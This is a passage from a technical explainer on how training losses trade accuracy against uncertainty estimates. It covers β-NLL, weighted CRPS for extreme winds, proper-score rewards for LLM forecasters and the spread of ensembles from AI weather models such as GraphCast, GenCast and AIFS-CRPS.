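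The same thing happened in a task where the network had to predict how a pushed object would slide. The log-score network fitted the easy cases very accurately but neglected some of the others, assigning them high uncertainty. The neglected cases contained the physical interactions that mattered most.

### Weighting the variance back in

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, called β-NLL (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, another name for the log score), multiplies each case's log score by $\sigma^{2\beta}$. The software treats this multiplier as a fixed number when it calculates gradients, so the network can't lower its loss by shrinking it. The gradient for the mean becomes

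$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary log score, and $\beta=1$ gives the squared-error gradient for the mean while the network still learns a variance. For the clear and foggy days with misses of 0.5 and 4 °C, the pulls are:

| Training loss | Pull of the clear day | Pull of the foggy day |
|---|---|---|
| Log score ($\beta=0$) | 2 | 0.25 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 1 | 1 |
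| $\beta=1$, or squared error | 0.5 | 4 |
| CRPS | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The CRPS row follows from the score's gradient for a bell curve, $2\Phi\big((\mu-y)/\sigma\big)-1$, which depends only on the error divided by the stated spread and never exceeds 1 in size. Training on the CRPS therefore also gives less weight to cases with a large stated spread, but the reduction is less severe than with the log score.

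Seitzer and colleagues tested the losses on standard datasets, robot simulations and images. The table gives some of their results. A higher log-likelihood means a better log score.

| Task | RMSE, log score | RMSE, β = 0.5 | RMSE, squared error | Log-likelihood, log score | Log-likelihood, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Energy" benchmark | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 | −3.22 | −2.41 |
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 7.97 | 9.28 |
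| Robot picking up an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 | 18.72 | 24.68 |

On these tasks β-NLL improved both measures, which suggests that ordinary log-score training had stopped at a poor solution. Other results show a trade-off between the two. On images of clothing, $\beta=0.5$ cut the RMSE from 0.170 to 0.125 but lowered the log-likelihood from 1,940 to 1,639. On images of handwritten digits, a network that used Student's $t$ distributions had by far the highest log-likelihood (4,291, against 2,220 for $\beta=0.5$) but also the largest RMSE (0.273, against 0.151).

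Training with squared error also gave the best RMSE, or one statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all 12 small benchmark datasets. The log score did so on five, $\beta=0.5$ on seven and $\beta=1$ on nine. Seitzer and colleagues recommend $\beta=0.5$ as a starting point but argue that no single loss suits every task, because high-variance cases may be either noise to ignore or hard cases to learn.

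### Is the conflict in the score or in the training?

There is a strong argument that the log score itself isn't to blame. For a given input, let the outcome have true mean $m$ and true variance $V$. The expected score is then

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{V+(\mu-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The best mean is $m$ whatever variance the network predicts, and with that mean, the best variance is $V$. The true distribution therefore has both the best mean and the best variance, and a flexible enough network with unlimited data and perfect training would find it. When accuracy suffers, the cause must be limited flexibility, limited data or imperfect training. The single-correction model was not flexible enough, because no value of $c$ suits both kinds of day. The sine-wave network was flexible enough, but its training stalled.

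Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, question how often training stalls. They compared several ways of learning means and variances on molecules, photographs of faces and tables of data. Networks that learned both jointly did well if the researchers trained them until the mean stopped improving and then rescaled the variances on held-out data. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that other researchers stopped training when the log score on validation data was best, while the mean was still improving.

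Training the mean and variance together made accuracy worse on some tasks and better on others. On four energy measures from a molecular dataset, training with the ordinary log score gave an MAE 4–7% higher than training with a constant variance, which is equivalent to using squared error. On California house prices, the log score gave an MAE about 6% lower.

The rescaling was essential because of a different fault, extreme overconfidence about new cases. A large network can fit every training point exactly, noise included. As its errors on those points approach zero, the variance gradient pushes the stated variance towards zero too. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some restraint, the log score of a sufficiently flexible model has no finite minimum, because it keeps falling as the variance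 shrinks.

The usual safeguard is regularisation, which penalises complicated fits. Wong-Toi and colleagues showed that the penalty must apply to both the mean and the variance, since penalising only one still leaves the score without a lower limit. As they changed the penalties, the solutions switched abruptly between two extremes. At one, the mean passed through every point and the stated noise vanished, while at the other, the mean was flat and the model attributed all the variation to noise. Useful fits lay in a fairly narrow region between them. The flat extreme is the clearest example of lost accuracy, and here the penalty on the mean causes the loss, so a better optimiser wouldn't help.

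β-NLL changes how cases pull on the mean, but it doesn't stop the variance from overfitting. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested this on networks that estimate the hidden parameters of a simulation. With $\beta=1$, the log score improved by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the gain from cross-fitting, which fits the variance to misses on data that the mean hasn't seen. The error of the mean barely changed and the forecasts stayed overconfident. A second loss, which separates the training of the mean from that of the variance, did no better.

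Jordahn and colleagues' remedy is to finish training the mean, then freeze the network and fit a simple variance formula to its intermediate calculations on held-out data, so accuracy can't fall. On one of the molecular energies, this gave an MAE of 5.64 and a log score of −3.46, against 5.89 and −2.93 for joint training (lower is better for both). For another energy, 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% as many as in the training set, were enough to beat the jointly trained networks on the log score. On house prices, β-NLL had a better log score than this method.

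Separating the two outputs makes the variance estimate worse if it has to use features that the network learned only for the mean. The "faithful" method that Stirn and colleagues proposed in 2023 trains the mean exactly as squared error would and stops the variance from influencing the shared part of the network. In Jordahn and colleagues' tests, it kept the accuracy of squared-error training, but its log score on the same molecular energy was only −2.32. A network that learns only to predict an average may not keep the information that shows when the average is unreliable. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) also proposes separate training, for problems where some ranges of outcomes are rare. Its gradient analysis matches Seitzer and colleagues' in showing that a large stated variance directly suppresses updates to the mean.

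### When uncertain cases should count for less

Weighting each observation by one over its variance stalls a network on a hard case, but it improves the network's mean when the case is only noisy. Suppose a model estimates a constant from equal numbers of quiet and noisy observations, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. For one observation of each kind, the plain average has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, and the weighted average has an error variance of 0.9. Squared-error training would give the plain average because it ignores the difference in noise.

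This may explain why Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, found that, contrary to the usual complaint, learning to predict the spread generally improved the central forecast. He added a second output for the spread to three existing forecasting networks and tested them on five electricity markets. Accuracy improved in 28 of 30 comparisons. Averaged over the markets, mean squared error fell by 2.6–16.5% and mean absolute error by 1.7–11.0%, depending on the network. The two exceptions were both on the German market, where one network's mean squared error rose from 0.453 to 0.479 and its mean absolute error rose slightly.

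Cataldo used β-NLL with $\beta=0.5$ for the bell-curve networks, so his training already included part of the remedy. He notes that Stirn and colleagues had found worse central forecasts for four networks, all much smaller than his and none built for time series. These results suggest that learning a spread has no fixed effect on accuracy. The effect depends partly on whether the cases with high stated variance are noisy or only hard to fit.

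### Training for extremes

Developers can deliberately create a similar conflict by changing how much each outcome counts in training. Giving windy days more weight in the average score to improve gale forecasts makes a proper score improper. If the true chance of a gale is 10% and gales count ten times as much as other days, the probability with the best expected score is 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%.

*Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in forecasts for 124 UK weather stations. The researchers used EMOS, a regression method that turns a raw ensemble into a forecast distribution, and trained one version on a CRPS weighted by the observed wind. On the windiest tenth or so of days, that version's CRPS was 26% better than a normally trained model's. But its Brier score for whether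 the wind would exceed the threshold was 18% worse, because it forecast strong winds far too often.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this. It keeps only the part of the CRPS integral above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{twCRPS}_\tau(F,y)=\int_\tau^\infty\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz .$$

The threshold-weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS computed after raising every forecast value and outcome below $\tau$ to $\tau$. Take an ensemble of 10, 14 and 18 m/s, an outcome of 16 m/s and a threshold of 15 m/s. The members become 15, 15 and 18 m/s, and the threshold-weighted score is 0.67 m/s. If the lowest member were 2 m/s instead of 10 m/s, the ordinary CRPS would rise from 1.56 to 2.44 m/s, but the threshold-weighted score would stay at 0.67 m/s. The score is still proper, but it ignores how the forecaster distributes probability below the threshold.

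Wessel and colleagues trained on 21 months of forecasts issued two days ahead and tested on the following 15 months. Training on the weighted score improved that score by about 0.8% on average when the threshold was each station's 80th percentile of wind speed, and by about 1.3% at the 90th percentile. The ordinary CRPS became worse. At the higher threshold, it worsened by 3.64% with a truncated normal distribution and 2.85% with a truncated logistic. Larger gains in the tail tended to come with larger declines in overall performance.

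EMOS has only a few adjustable numbers. If its distribution has the wrong shape, settings that fit strong winds will fit ordinary winds less well. Two compromises softened the trade-off:

- Training on the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the weighted score kept nearly all of the tail improvement for the truncated normal and cut the overall loss to 1.58%. For the truncated logistic the loss was 1.75%.
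- Averaging the probabilities from an ordinary model and a tail-trained one, with 60% of the weight on the ordinary model, kept most of the tail improvement and removed most of the loss. A user can change this mix without retraining.

The amount of data also mattered. Training on the weighted score brought little benefit at single stations and gave consistent gains only when the researchers pooled data from enough stations. The higher threshold required more stations.

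A better score in the tail doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities there. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) therefore added a direct penalty for miscalibration. They measured overall miscalibration with the PIT version of the calibration area. Their tail measure applied a similar check to winds above 12.5 m/s and also compared how often such winds occurred with how often the model forecast them. They tested EMOS and two neural networks, one that outputs the location and scale of a truncated normal distribution and a generative one that produces samples without assuming a distribution's shape. The table shows changes relative to training on the ordinary CRPS, and positive numbers are improvements.

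| Model | Addition to the CRPS | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| EMOS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Network with a fixed shape | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Network with a fixed shape | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |
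| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |

The 187% figure overstates the harm, because EMOS was already well calibrated overall and its absolute gain in the tail was larger than its absolute loss elsewhere. The tail penalty worsened the CRPS much less for the two networks than for EMOS, which fits the view that limited models cause part of the conflict. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS worsened the ordinary CRPS by 0.15% or less for all three models, so that pattern did not appear. Flexibility alone didn't produce calibrated tails, however. When the fixed-shape network was trained 100 times with different random starting points, the CRPS hardly varied, but tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor.

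If a model can represent the true distribution, neither penalty creates a conflict, because both are zero there. A simulation by Wessel and colleagues shows how the choice can arise when it can't. They mixed two imperfect forecasts, one calibrated overall and the other only in the tail. The log score was best with 72% of the weight on the first forecast, and this mixture was calibrated in neither sense. A strong enough penalty moved all the weight to one forecast or the other, depending on whether it measured overall or tail miscalibration.

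### Yes-or-no questions and language models

The probability in a yes-or-no forecast also fixes the variance of the outcome. For example, a 30% chance implies a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model therefore can't reduce its penalty for a miss by stating more uncertainty while keeping the same probability. The choice of training score can still matter, because different proper scores emphasise different probabilities. The gradient of the log score is $(p-y)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, which grows very large for confident mistakes, while that of the Brier score is only $2(p-y)$.

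In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using five proper scores as rewards. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,076 training questions, each ending in a probability. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose an event happens and two answers gave it probabilities of 2% and 10%. Their log rewards differ by 1.61 and their Brier rewards by 0.15. For answers of 42% and 50%, the differences are 0.17 and 0.09. So the log reward gives the first comparison about nine times as much weight as the second, while the Brier reward gives it less than twice as much.

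The researchers tested the models on 965 held-out questions. In the table, ranking ability is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random event that didn't. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Lower is better for every measure except ranking ability.

| Training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking ability |
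|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log reward, main run | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier reward, main run | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log reward, average of three repeats | 0.1651 | 0.5126 | 0.043 | 0.740 |
| Brier reward, average of three repeats | 0.1662 | 0.5242 | 0.066 | 0.740 |

In the main run, the Brier and log rewards each produced the best result among all five on its own score. Brier training also gave the best ranking ability, and log training the lowest calibration error. When the researchers repeated both conditions with three random seeds, Brier training lost its advantage on the Brier score and tied on ranking ability. Log training's advantage on the log score was more robust, since all three of its repeats beat all three Brier repeats. Log training was also better calibrated on average. The evidence for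 a trade-off in the headline scores is therefore weak.

Turtel and colleagues found a more stable difference when they used a statistical model to split forecast errors into bias, noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and a lack of information about the outcome. In the repeats, Brier training gave forecasts with more information, while log training gave forecasts with less bias and noise. These differences nearly cancelled out in the Brier score. The study covers one language model and one set of training settings, so the pattern may not carry over to others.

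Some researchers attach a spread to a yes-or-no probability to describe uncertainty about the probability. Outcomes alone can't teach a model what that spread should be. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two distributions for an event's probability, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2). Both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. Both get the same log score whether or not the event happens, because the chance of a yes depends only on the mean.

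Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to adjust another model's probability, using both the outcomes and the distribution of human forecasts for each question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, that distribution shows how much people disagreed, while on the prediction market Polymarket it shows how much the price moved over time. Although these are different quantities, the spread the small model learned predicted forecasting errors more reliably than language models' own statements of confidence did.

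## Why can training weather models for smaller errors spoil their ensembles?

Training a network to estimate its uncertainty can make its central forecast worse. In weather forecasting, training for smaller errors can also damage the uncertainty estimates. Developers trained most early AI weather models to produce a single forecast with the smallest possible error. To get probabilities from such a model, forecasters have to run it many times as an ensemble. If training has made the forecasts too smooth, the runs stay too close together and the ensemble is overconfident.

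### Why an average beats its members

In 1974 the atmospheric scientist Leith showed that the average of many equally plausible forecasts has a smaller typical error than a single one of them. Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members and is perfect, in the sense that the real temperature $y$ behaves like one more member. The temperature and the members are then independent draws from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\bar x$ for the ensemble mean and split its miss into two parts:

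$$y-\bar x=(y-\mu)-(\bar x-\mu).$$

The variance of $y-\mu$ is $\sigma^2$. The variance of $\bar x-\mu$ is $\sigma^2/M$, because averaging $M$ independent draws divides the variance by $M$. The two parts are independent, so their variances add:

$$E(y-\bar x)^2=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1M\Big).$$

A single member has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, and the mean of a very large ensemble has $\sigma^2$. Averaging therefore reduces the RMSE by a factor of up to $\sqrt2$, or 29%. Averaging nine members reduces it by 25%.

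Averaging helps only if the members start from errors that forecasters could really have made. *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method* (Toth and Kalnay, 1995) illustrates this with a simple model of a moving storm. If the members differ in something that the original estimate of the weather had right, their average is worse than the unperturbed forecast. If the differences are realistic, averaging removes the features on which the members disagree and keeps the ones they share, which does more than blur the map. In tests at the US National Meteorological Center, the mean of ten members beat a single forecast that the researchers had smoothed as well as they could.

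Toth and Kalnay also recall Leith's finding that pulling forecasts towards climatology can reduce some measures of error further. The effect is clearest for a day too far ahead to predict at all. *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* (2022) notes that the squared error of a single realistic forecast levels off at twice the variance of the climate. At the weather station, where temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C, a forecast of realistic but unrelated weather has an RMSE of 2.83 °C, compared with 2 °C for a forecast that always gives the long-run average.

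Suppose a developer alters the model so that its forecasts keep only a fraction $a$ of the natural departures from the average. The squared error of a single forecast becomes $4(1+a^2)$, which falls as $a$ shrinks. The table shows the results for a large ensemble of such forecasts, with the CRPS calculated from the earlier formula for a bell curve with a misstated spread.

| Share of natural variation kept | RMSE of one forecast (°C) | RMSE of ensemble mean (°C) | Spread ÷ error | CRPS of ensemble (°C) |
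|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.60 |

Halving the ensemble members' variation around their mean cuts the RMSE of a single forecast by 21% but makes the ensemble's CRPS 8% worse. The ensemble mean does not become more accurate, because averaging already removes the error that smoothing removes.

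### The ratio of spread to error

Meteorologists routinely check an ensemble by comparing its spread with the error of its mean. In a perfect ensemble the average variance among the members, calculated by dividing by $M-1$, estimates $\sigma^2$, while the squared error of the mean estimates $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$. So the ratio

$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\times\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}}$$

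should be 1. A ratio below 1 suggests overconfidence, and one above 1 suggests underconfidence. Without the correction, a perfect nine-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.95 and look slightly overconfident. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, use $(M+1)/(M-1)$ under the square root because they calculate the variance by dividing by $M$. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) corrects the error instead, multiplying each squared miss by $M/(M+1)$. The three versions are equivalent.

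A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that an ensemble is calibrated, however, because two faults can cancel, as Dirkson and Buehner (2025) show in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* Suppose the members of a large ensemble at the weather station vary too much over the year, with a variance of 6 when the real variance is 4. The ensemble mean has a variance of 3.6, and the variance within the ensemble is 2.4. If the covariance between the ensemble mean and the temperature is 2.6, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is $3.6+4-2\times2.6=2.4$, so the ratio is exactly 1. But when the ensemble mean is 3.6 °C above normal, the temperature is on average only 2.6 °C above normal, so the ensemble exaggerates departures from normal.

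Dirkson and Buehner found that rank-based checks and Hersbach's miscalibration term can miss the same fault, which they argue is plausible in operational ensembles. Developers who adjust the spread until the ratio looks right can therefore make the forecasts worse. The ratio is more dependable for comparing versions of one model, because most other things stay the same.

### Testing AI models with lagged ensembles

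Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, tested whether AI models with smaller errors also made better ensembles. Such comparisons are usually unfair because each team perturbs the starting conditions in its own way, so the score depends on the perturbations as well as the model. They are also cumbersome, since a 50-member ensemble for one variable can take up several terabytes.

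The researchers avoided both problems with the lagged ensemble, a method that Hoffman and Kalnay introduced in 1983. For each target time, they collected nine forecasts from the same model, started 12 hours apart. A nominal five-day forecast combined runs that had started between three and seven days before the target. The method has no settings to tune and treats every model alike. Nobody could issue these forecasts in real time, because four of the nine runs start after the nominal start time, but they work well for evaluating a model on past weather.

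Brenowitz and colleagues first checked the method on ECMWF's physics-based model. For five-day forecasts, the CRPS of the model's lagged ensemble rose and fell across start dates much like that of ECMWF's operational ensemble.

They then used forecasts started every 12 hours from 2 January to 29 October 2018, a period outside the training data of all the AI models. For the truth they took ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. For lead times of two to eight days, they calculated four measures:

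- the RMSE of the central run, as a test of a single forecast
- the RMSE of the nine-run average
- the spread of the nine runs
- the CRPS of the whole ensemble

On the RMSE of a single forecast, GraphCast beat both Pangu-Weather and the physics-based model, and its advantage grew with lead time. On the CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean, the three models were nearly tied. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS at many lead times for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, which forecasters use to follow large-scale weather patterns. For a given error of the ensemble mean, GraphCast's runs also had less spread than the other models' runs.

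GraphCast and Pangu-Weather differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show the cause. The researchers suspected the training horizon. GraphCast's developers trained it on errors added up over as much as three days of six-hour steps, with each output serving as the next input. Pangu-Weather's developers trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, each on a single step.

Brenowitz and colleagues varied only the training horizon of one model design, the spherical Fourier neural operator (SFNO). They trained a base version on a single six-hour step, then continued its training on two steps, three, and so on up to 11 (66 hours). They compared the versions with 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps. For temperature about 1.5 km up, the RMSE of a single forecast fell markedly as the horizon grew, until it approached that of ECMWF's physics-based model. The CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble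 mean improved much less. The ensemble's spread shrank relative to its error with each longer horizon, whereas the two stayed about equal in the physics-based model.

Even the small gain in CRPS may be overstated, because for this test the researchers used the ordinary CRPS formula, which favours models with less spread when ensembles are small. In the station example, halving the natural variation makes the true CRPS 8% worse, but with nine members the ordinary formula would show a loss of only 2%. The RMSE of a nine-member mean also favours models with less spread.

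The spread results also need care because the nine members are not interchangeable. A run started three days before the target is usually better than one started seven days before, so even a good model's ratio need not be 1. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore used the physics-based model's lagged ensemble as the benchmark. They weighted all nine runs equally, although they expected that favouring the recent ones would improve the scores. Their conclusions did not depend on having nine members, and the ranking of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather was similar with three.

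### Why a long training horizon smooths forecasts

Training a model on squared error favours forecasts near the mean of the possible outcomes, because the mean has the lowest expected squared error. On the earlier cold-front day, when 16 and 24 °C were equally likely, a model that picks one of the two at random is right half the time and wrong by 8 °C the other half, so its RMSE is 5.66 °C. A model that forecasts 20 °C is always wrong by 4 °C. Its RMSE is lower by exactly Leith's factor of $\sqrt2$, even though the temperature will never be 20 °C.

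The position of a front is usually fairly certain six hours ahead, so the mean of the possible outcomes still contains a sharp front. Training on one six-hour step therefore leaves most of the detail intact. At 66 hours the front could be in many places, and the mean is a broad, weak change in temperature. Because the same network makes every step, penalties on the later steps push it to weaken whatever it can't place accurately.

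Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that training over many steps acts much like ensemble averaging. That would explain why the lagged ensembles gained so little from it, since averaging nine runs had already removed much of the same error. But the loss of spread is harmful, because if all nine runs forecast about 20 °C, the ensemble gives almost no chance to 16 or 24 °C.

One remedy is to train on single steps instead of long horizons, as Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) did with SFNO in *Huge ensembles*. They also compared versions with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion learned weights, and picked the largest because the ratio of spread to error in its lagged ensemble was closest to 1. The larger versions work at a finer internal resolution, which seems to matter. When Brenowitz and colleagues made only SFNO's internal resolution finer, its ensembles spread more, but their skill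 did not improve significantly. Training at the finest setting took 89 hours instead of about seven.

Mahesh and colleagues then trained 29 copies of the model from different random starting weights and perturbed the starting weather in the directions in which the model's errors grow fastest. The resulting ensemble was calibrated. Its members kept their fine detail throughout the forecast, while the ensemble mean became smoother, as it should.

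Perturbing the starting weather of an existing single-forecast model achieves less. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, built 50-member ensembles from GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO with four kinds of perturbation, from random noise to patterns of fast-growing error. These ensembles narrowed but did not close the gap to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and to AIFS ENS, an AI model trained to produce probabilities. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of perturbation, which fits the view that training had already limited how far the runs could diverge.

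### Training on the distribution itself

Developers can also train a model to produce realistic draws from the distribution. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts each 12-hour step from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a plausible weather map. Different noise gives a different map, so repeated runs form an ensemble. The developers trained the model on single steps only, using weather from 1979 to 2018.

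A test on 2019 weather compared GenCast's 50-member ensembles with ECMWF's operational ensemble across 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast's CRPS was significantly better on 97.4% of them. The RMSE of its ensemble mean was as good or better on 96%, and significantly better on 82%. Its ratio of spread to error was usually close to 1. GenCast therefore improved both accuracy and skill without losing calibration.

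An ensemble that the same researchers made by perturbing GraphCast beat ECMWF's on CRPS in only 27% of cases, and its ratio was consistently below 1. GraphCast's smoothness also biased quantities calculated from its forecasts, such as wind speed. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 m/s, with equal chances of coming from the west or the south. The average is 5 m/s from each direction, which combines to a speed of only 7.1 m/s. Price and colleagues found a large bias towards weak winds in GraphCast and very little in GenCast.

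The researchers scored each model against a single best estimate of the weather, as is standard. This affects the calibration results at very short lead times, where it favours ensembles with too little spread because the score doesn't account for errors in the estimate.

In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) at ECMWF trained a network directly on a version of the CRPS. The network produced two or four forecasts from the same starting weather, each with its own random noise, and they scored the group against what happened. In the cold-front example, two forecasts of 20 °C would score 4 °C every time. Two forecasts that are each 16 or 24 °C at random would average only 2 °C, after a correction for the small size of the group. Squared error would be lower for the 20 °C forecasts.

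The later stages of this training covered up to 12 six-hour steps, or 72 hours, slightly more than the longest horizon in the SFNO test. AIFS-CRPS forecasts kept realistic detail for the whole forecast range, while a version of AIFS trained on squared error lost fine detail as lead time grew. The smoothing therefore comes from combining a long horizon with a score that is lowest when the model forecasts the mean, not from the long horizon alone.

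Lang and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from AIFS-CRPS and ECMWF's physics-based model from February to September 2024. For most variables above the surface, such as 500 hPa height, AIFS-CRPS improved on the physics-based ensemble by 5–20%, with a lower CRPS and a lower RMSE of the ensemble mean. But its spread was too large outside the tropics for several variables, and for 500 hPa height its spread matched its error less well than the physics-based ensemble's did. The likely cause is that AIFS-CRPS started from perturbations designed for the physics-based model, which has larger errors and needs more spread. The ratio of spread to error alone would therefore have favored the physics-based ensemble, despite its higher CRPS and RMSE.

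AIFS-CRPS was often worse than the physics-based ensemble at 100 hPa and above, roughly 16 km up, where the training score gave little weight to errors. The finer-resolution version predicted rain better than the physics-based ensemble for about eight days but worse towards the end of the 15-day range, probably because it had too little spread. In a separate test on 2018–2022, the coarser version predicted the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow, eastward-moving pattern of tropical wind and rain, with higher correlation and lower RMSE than the physics-based model, and its spread was close to its error. Lang and colleagues concluded that these gains came from better forecasts of the pattern's movement, not from understating its strength, which can also reduce the RMSE.

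Several of GenCast's developers later built FGN, which also gets its spread from training on a probabilistic score instead of diffusion. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares FGN mainly with GenCast and does so in the operational setting, whereas GenCast's original test used reconstructed past weather. FGN underlies WeatherNext2, which improved on ECMWF's raw ensemble in the temperature comparison described earlier.

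### When the ensemble mean hides the damage

Diffusion models are slow. GenCast, for example, runs its network 39 times for every 12-hour step. Researchers have tried to compress such models into versions that need one run per step, and their results show that an ensemble can lose calibration while its mean stays accurate. Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, compressed GenCast in three ways and tested 25-member ensembles on ten-day forecasts from 12 start dates in 2022. Two existing methods gave competitive ensemble means at short lead times, but their ensembles had too little spread and their CRPS deteriorated faster than the third method's.

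The third method was Yang and colleagues' own. Its training score adds the error of the ensemble mean to a multivariate version of the CRPS that compares the whole ensemble with GenCast's. They compared only the ensemble mean with the real weather, because training every member towards the same observation could make the members too alike. Of the three compressed models, theirs had the lowest RMSE, had a CRPS close to GenCast's, and kept the most of GenCast's spread. The test used only 12 start dates, so small differences between the methods mean little, but the other two models lost spread, the same fault that appeared in the SFNO test.

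| Ensemble | CRPS | RMSE of ensemble mean | Spread and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast, against ECMWF's ensemble | Significantly better in 97.4% of cases | As good or better in 96% | Ratio usually close to 1 |
| Perturbed GraphCast, against ECMWF's ensemble | Better in 27% of cases | – | Ratio below 1 |
| AIFS-CRPS, against ECMWF's ensemble | 5–20% better for most variables above the surface | 5–20% better for most variables above the surface | Too much spread outside the tropics for several variables |
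| GenCast compressed by existing methods, against GenCast | Deteriorates faster with lead time | Competitive at short lead times | Too little spread |

A model trained on squared error can still have the lowest RMSE. If it learned the mean of the possible outcomes perfectly, its RMSE would be $\sigma$. The mean of a perfect 50-member ensemble would have an RMSE 1% higher, because averaging 50 members leaves some noise. The RMSE would be 2% higher for the mean of 25 members and 41% higher for a single member. GraphCast's forecasts resemble GenCast's ensemble mean much more than a single member, so comparing GraphCast with one GenCast run on RMSE would heavily favour GraphCast, even if GenCast's ensemble were better on every other measure.

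## How often do accuracy and uncertainty rankings disagree in real comparisons?

GraphCast made the smallest errors of three weather models, but its lagged ensembles were not the best. In comparisons from business, psychology and machine learning, accuracy and uncertainty rankings disagree strongly on some data and hardly at all on other data. Researchers often summarise the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the forecasters in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

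### Customers who buy irregularly

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) reports one of the widest disagreements. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, a US marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and they compared 25 methods for forecasting the monthly spending of 1,887 customers. The methods ranged from simple rules to neural networks that learn from all customers at once. At eight dates, three months apart, each method forecast the next six months using only earlier data.

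The comparison ranked methods on accuracy by RMSE, divided by the error of a forecast that repeats the value from the same month of the previous year. It ranked them on uncertainty by the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. Conformal prediction built every method's intervals from its own past errors, so the comparison reflects the pattern of those errors and doesn't test any model's built-in estimate of uncertainty.

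Islam and Mohammed also sorted customers by how often they buy and how much the amounts vary. Smooth customers buy often and in similar amounts, erratic customers buy often but in varying amounts, intermittent customers buy rarely but in similar amounts, and lumpy customers buy rarely and in varying amounts. The last column of the table shows how often the company's own 95% intervals contained the outcome.

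| Customers | Rank correlation, accuracy and intervals | Largest move between rankings | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39 | 16 places | 86% |
| Smooth | 0.61 | 11 places | 93% |
| Erratic | 0.55 | 12 places | 88% |
| Lumpy | 0.31 | 16 places | 74% |
| Intermittent | 0.02 | 16 places | 74% |

The most accurate method overall ranked eleventh on intervals. With only 25 methods, the correlations between accuracy and interval rankings are imprecise. The rough 95% range is 0 to 0.68 overall and −0.38 to 0.41 for intermittent customers, who supply only 4% of the scored records. The gap between regular and irregular customers is better supported than any single correlation.

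If every method's errors had the same bell-curve shape, each interval's width would be the same multiple of that method's typical error, and the accuracy and uncertainty rankings would agree. When customers buy irregularly, interval width is no longer a fixed multiple of typical error. Suppose a customer spends $1,000 in three months out of ten and nothing in the others, and three forecasters each predict a fixed amount every month. Their 80% conformal intervals extend equally far above and below the forecast.

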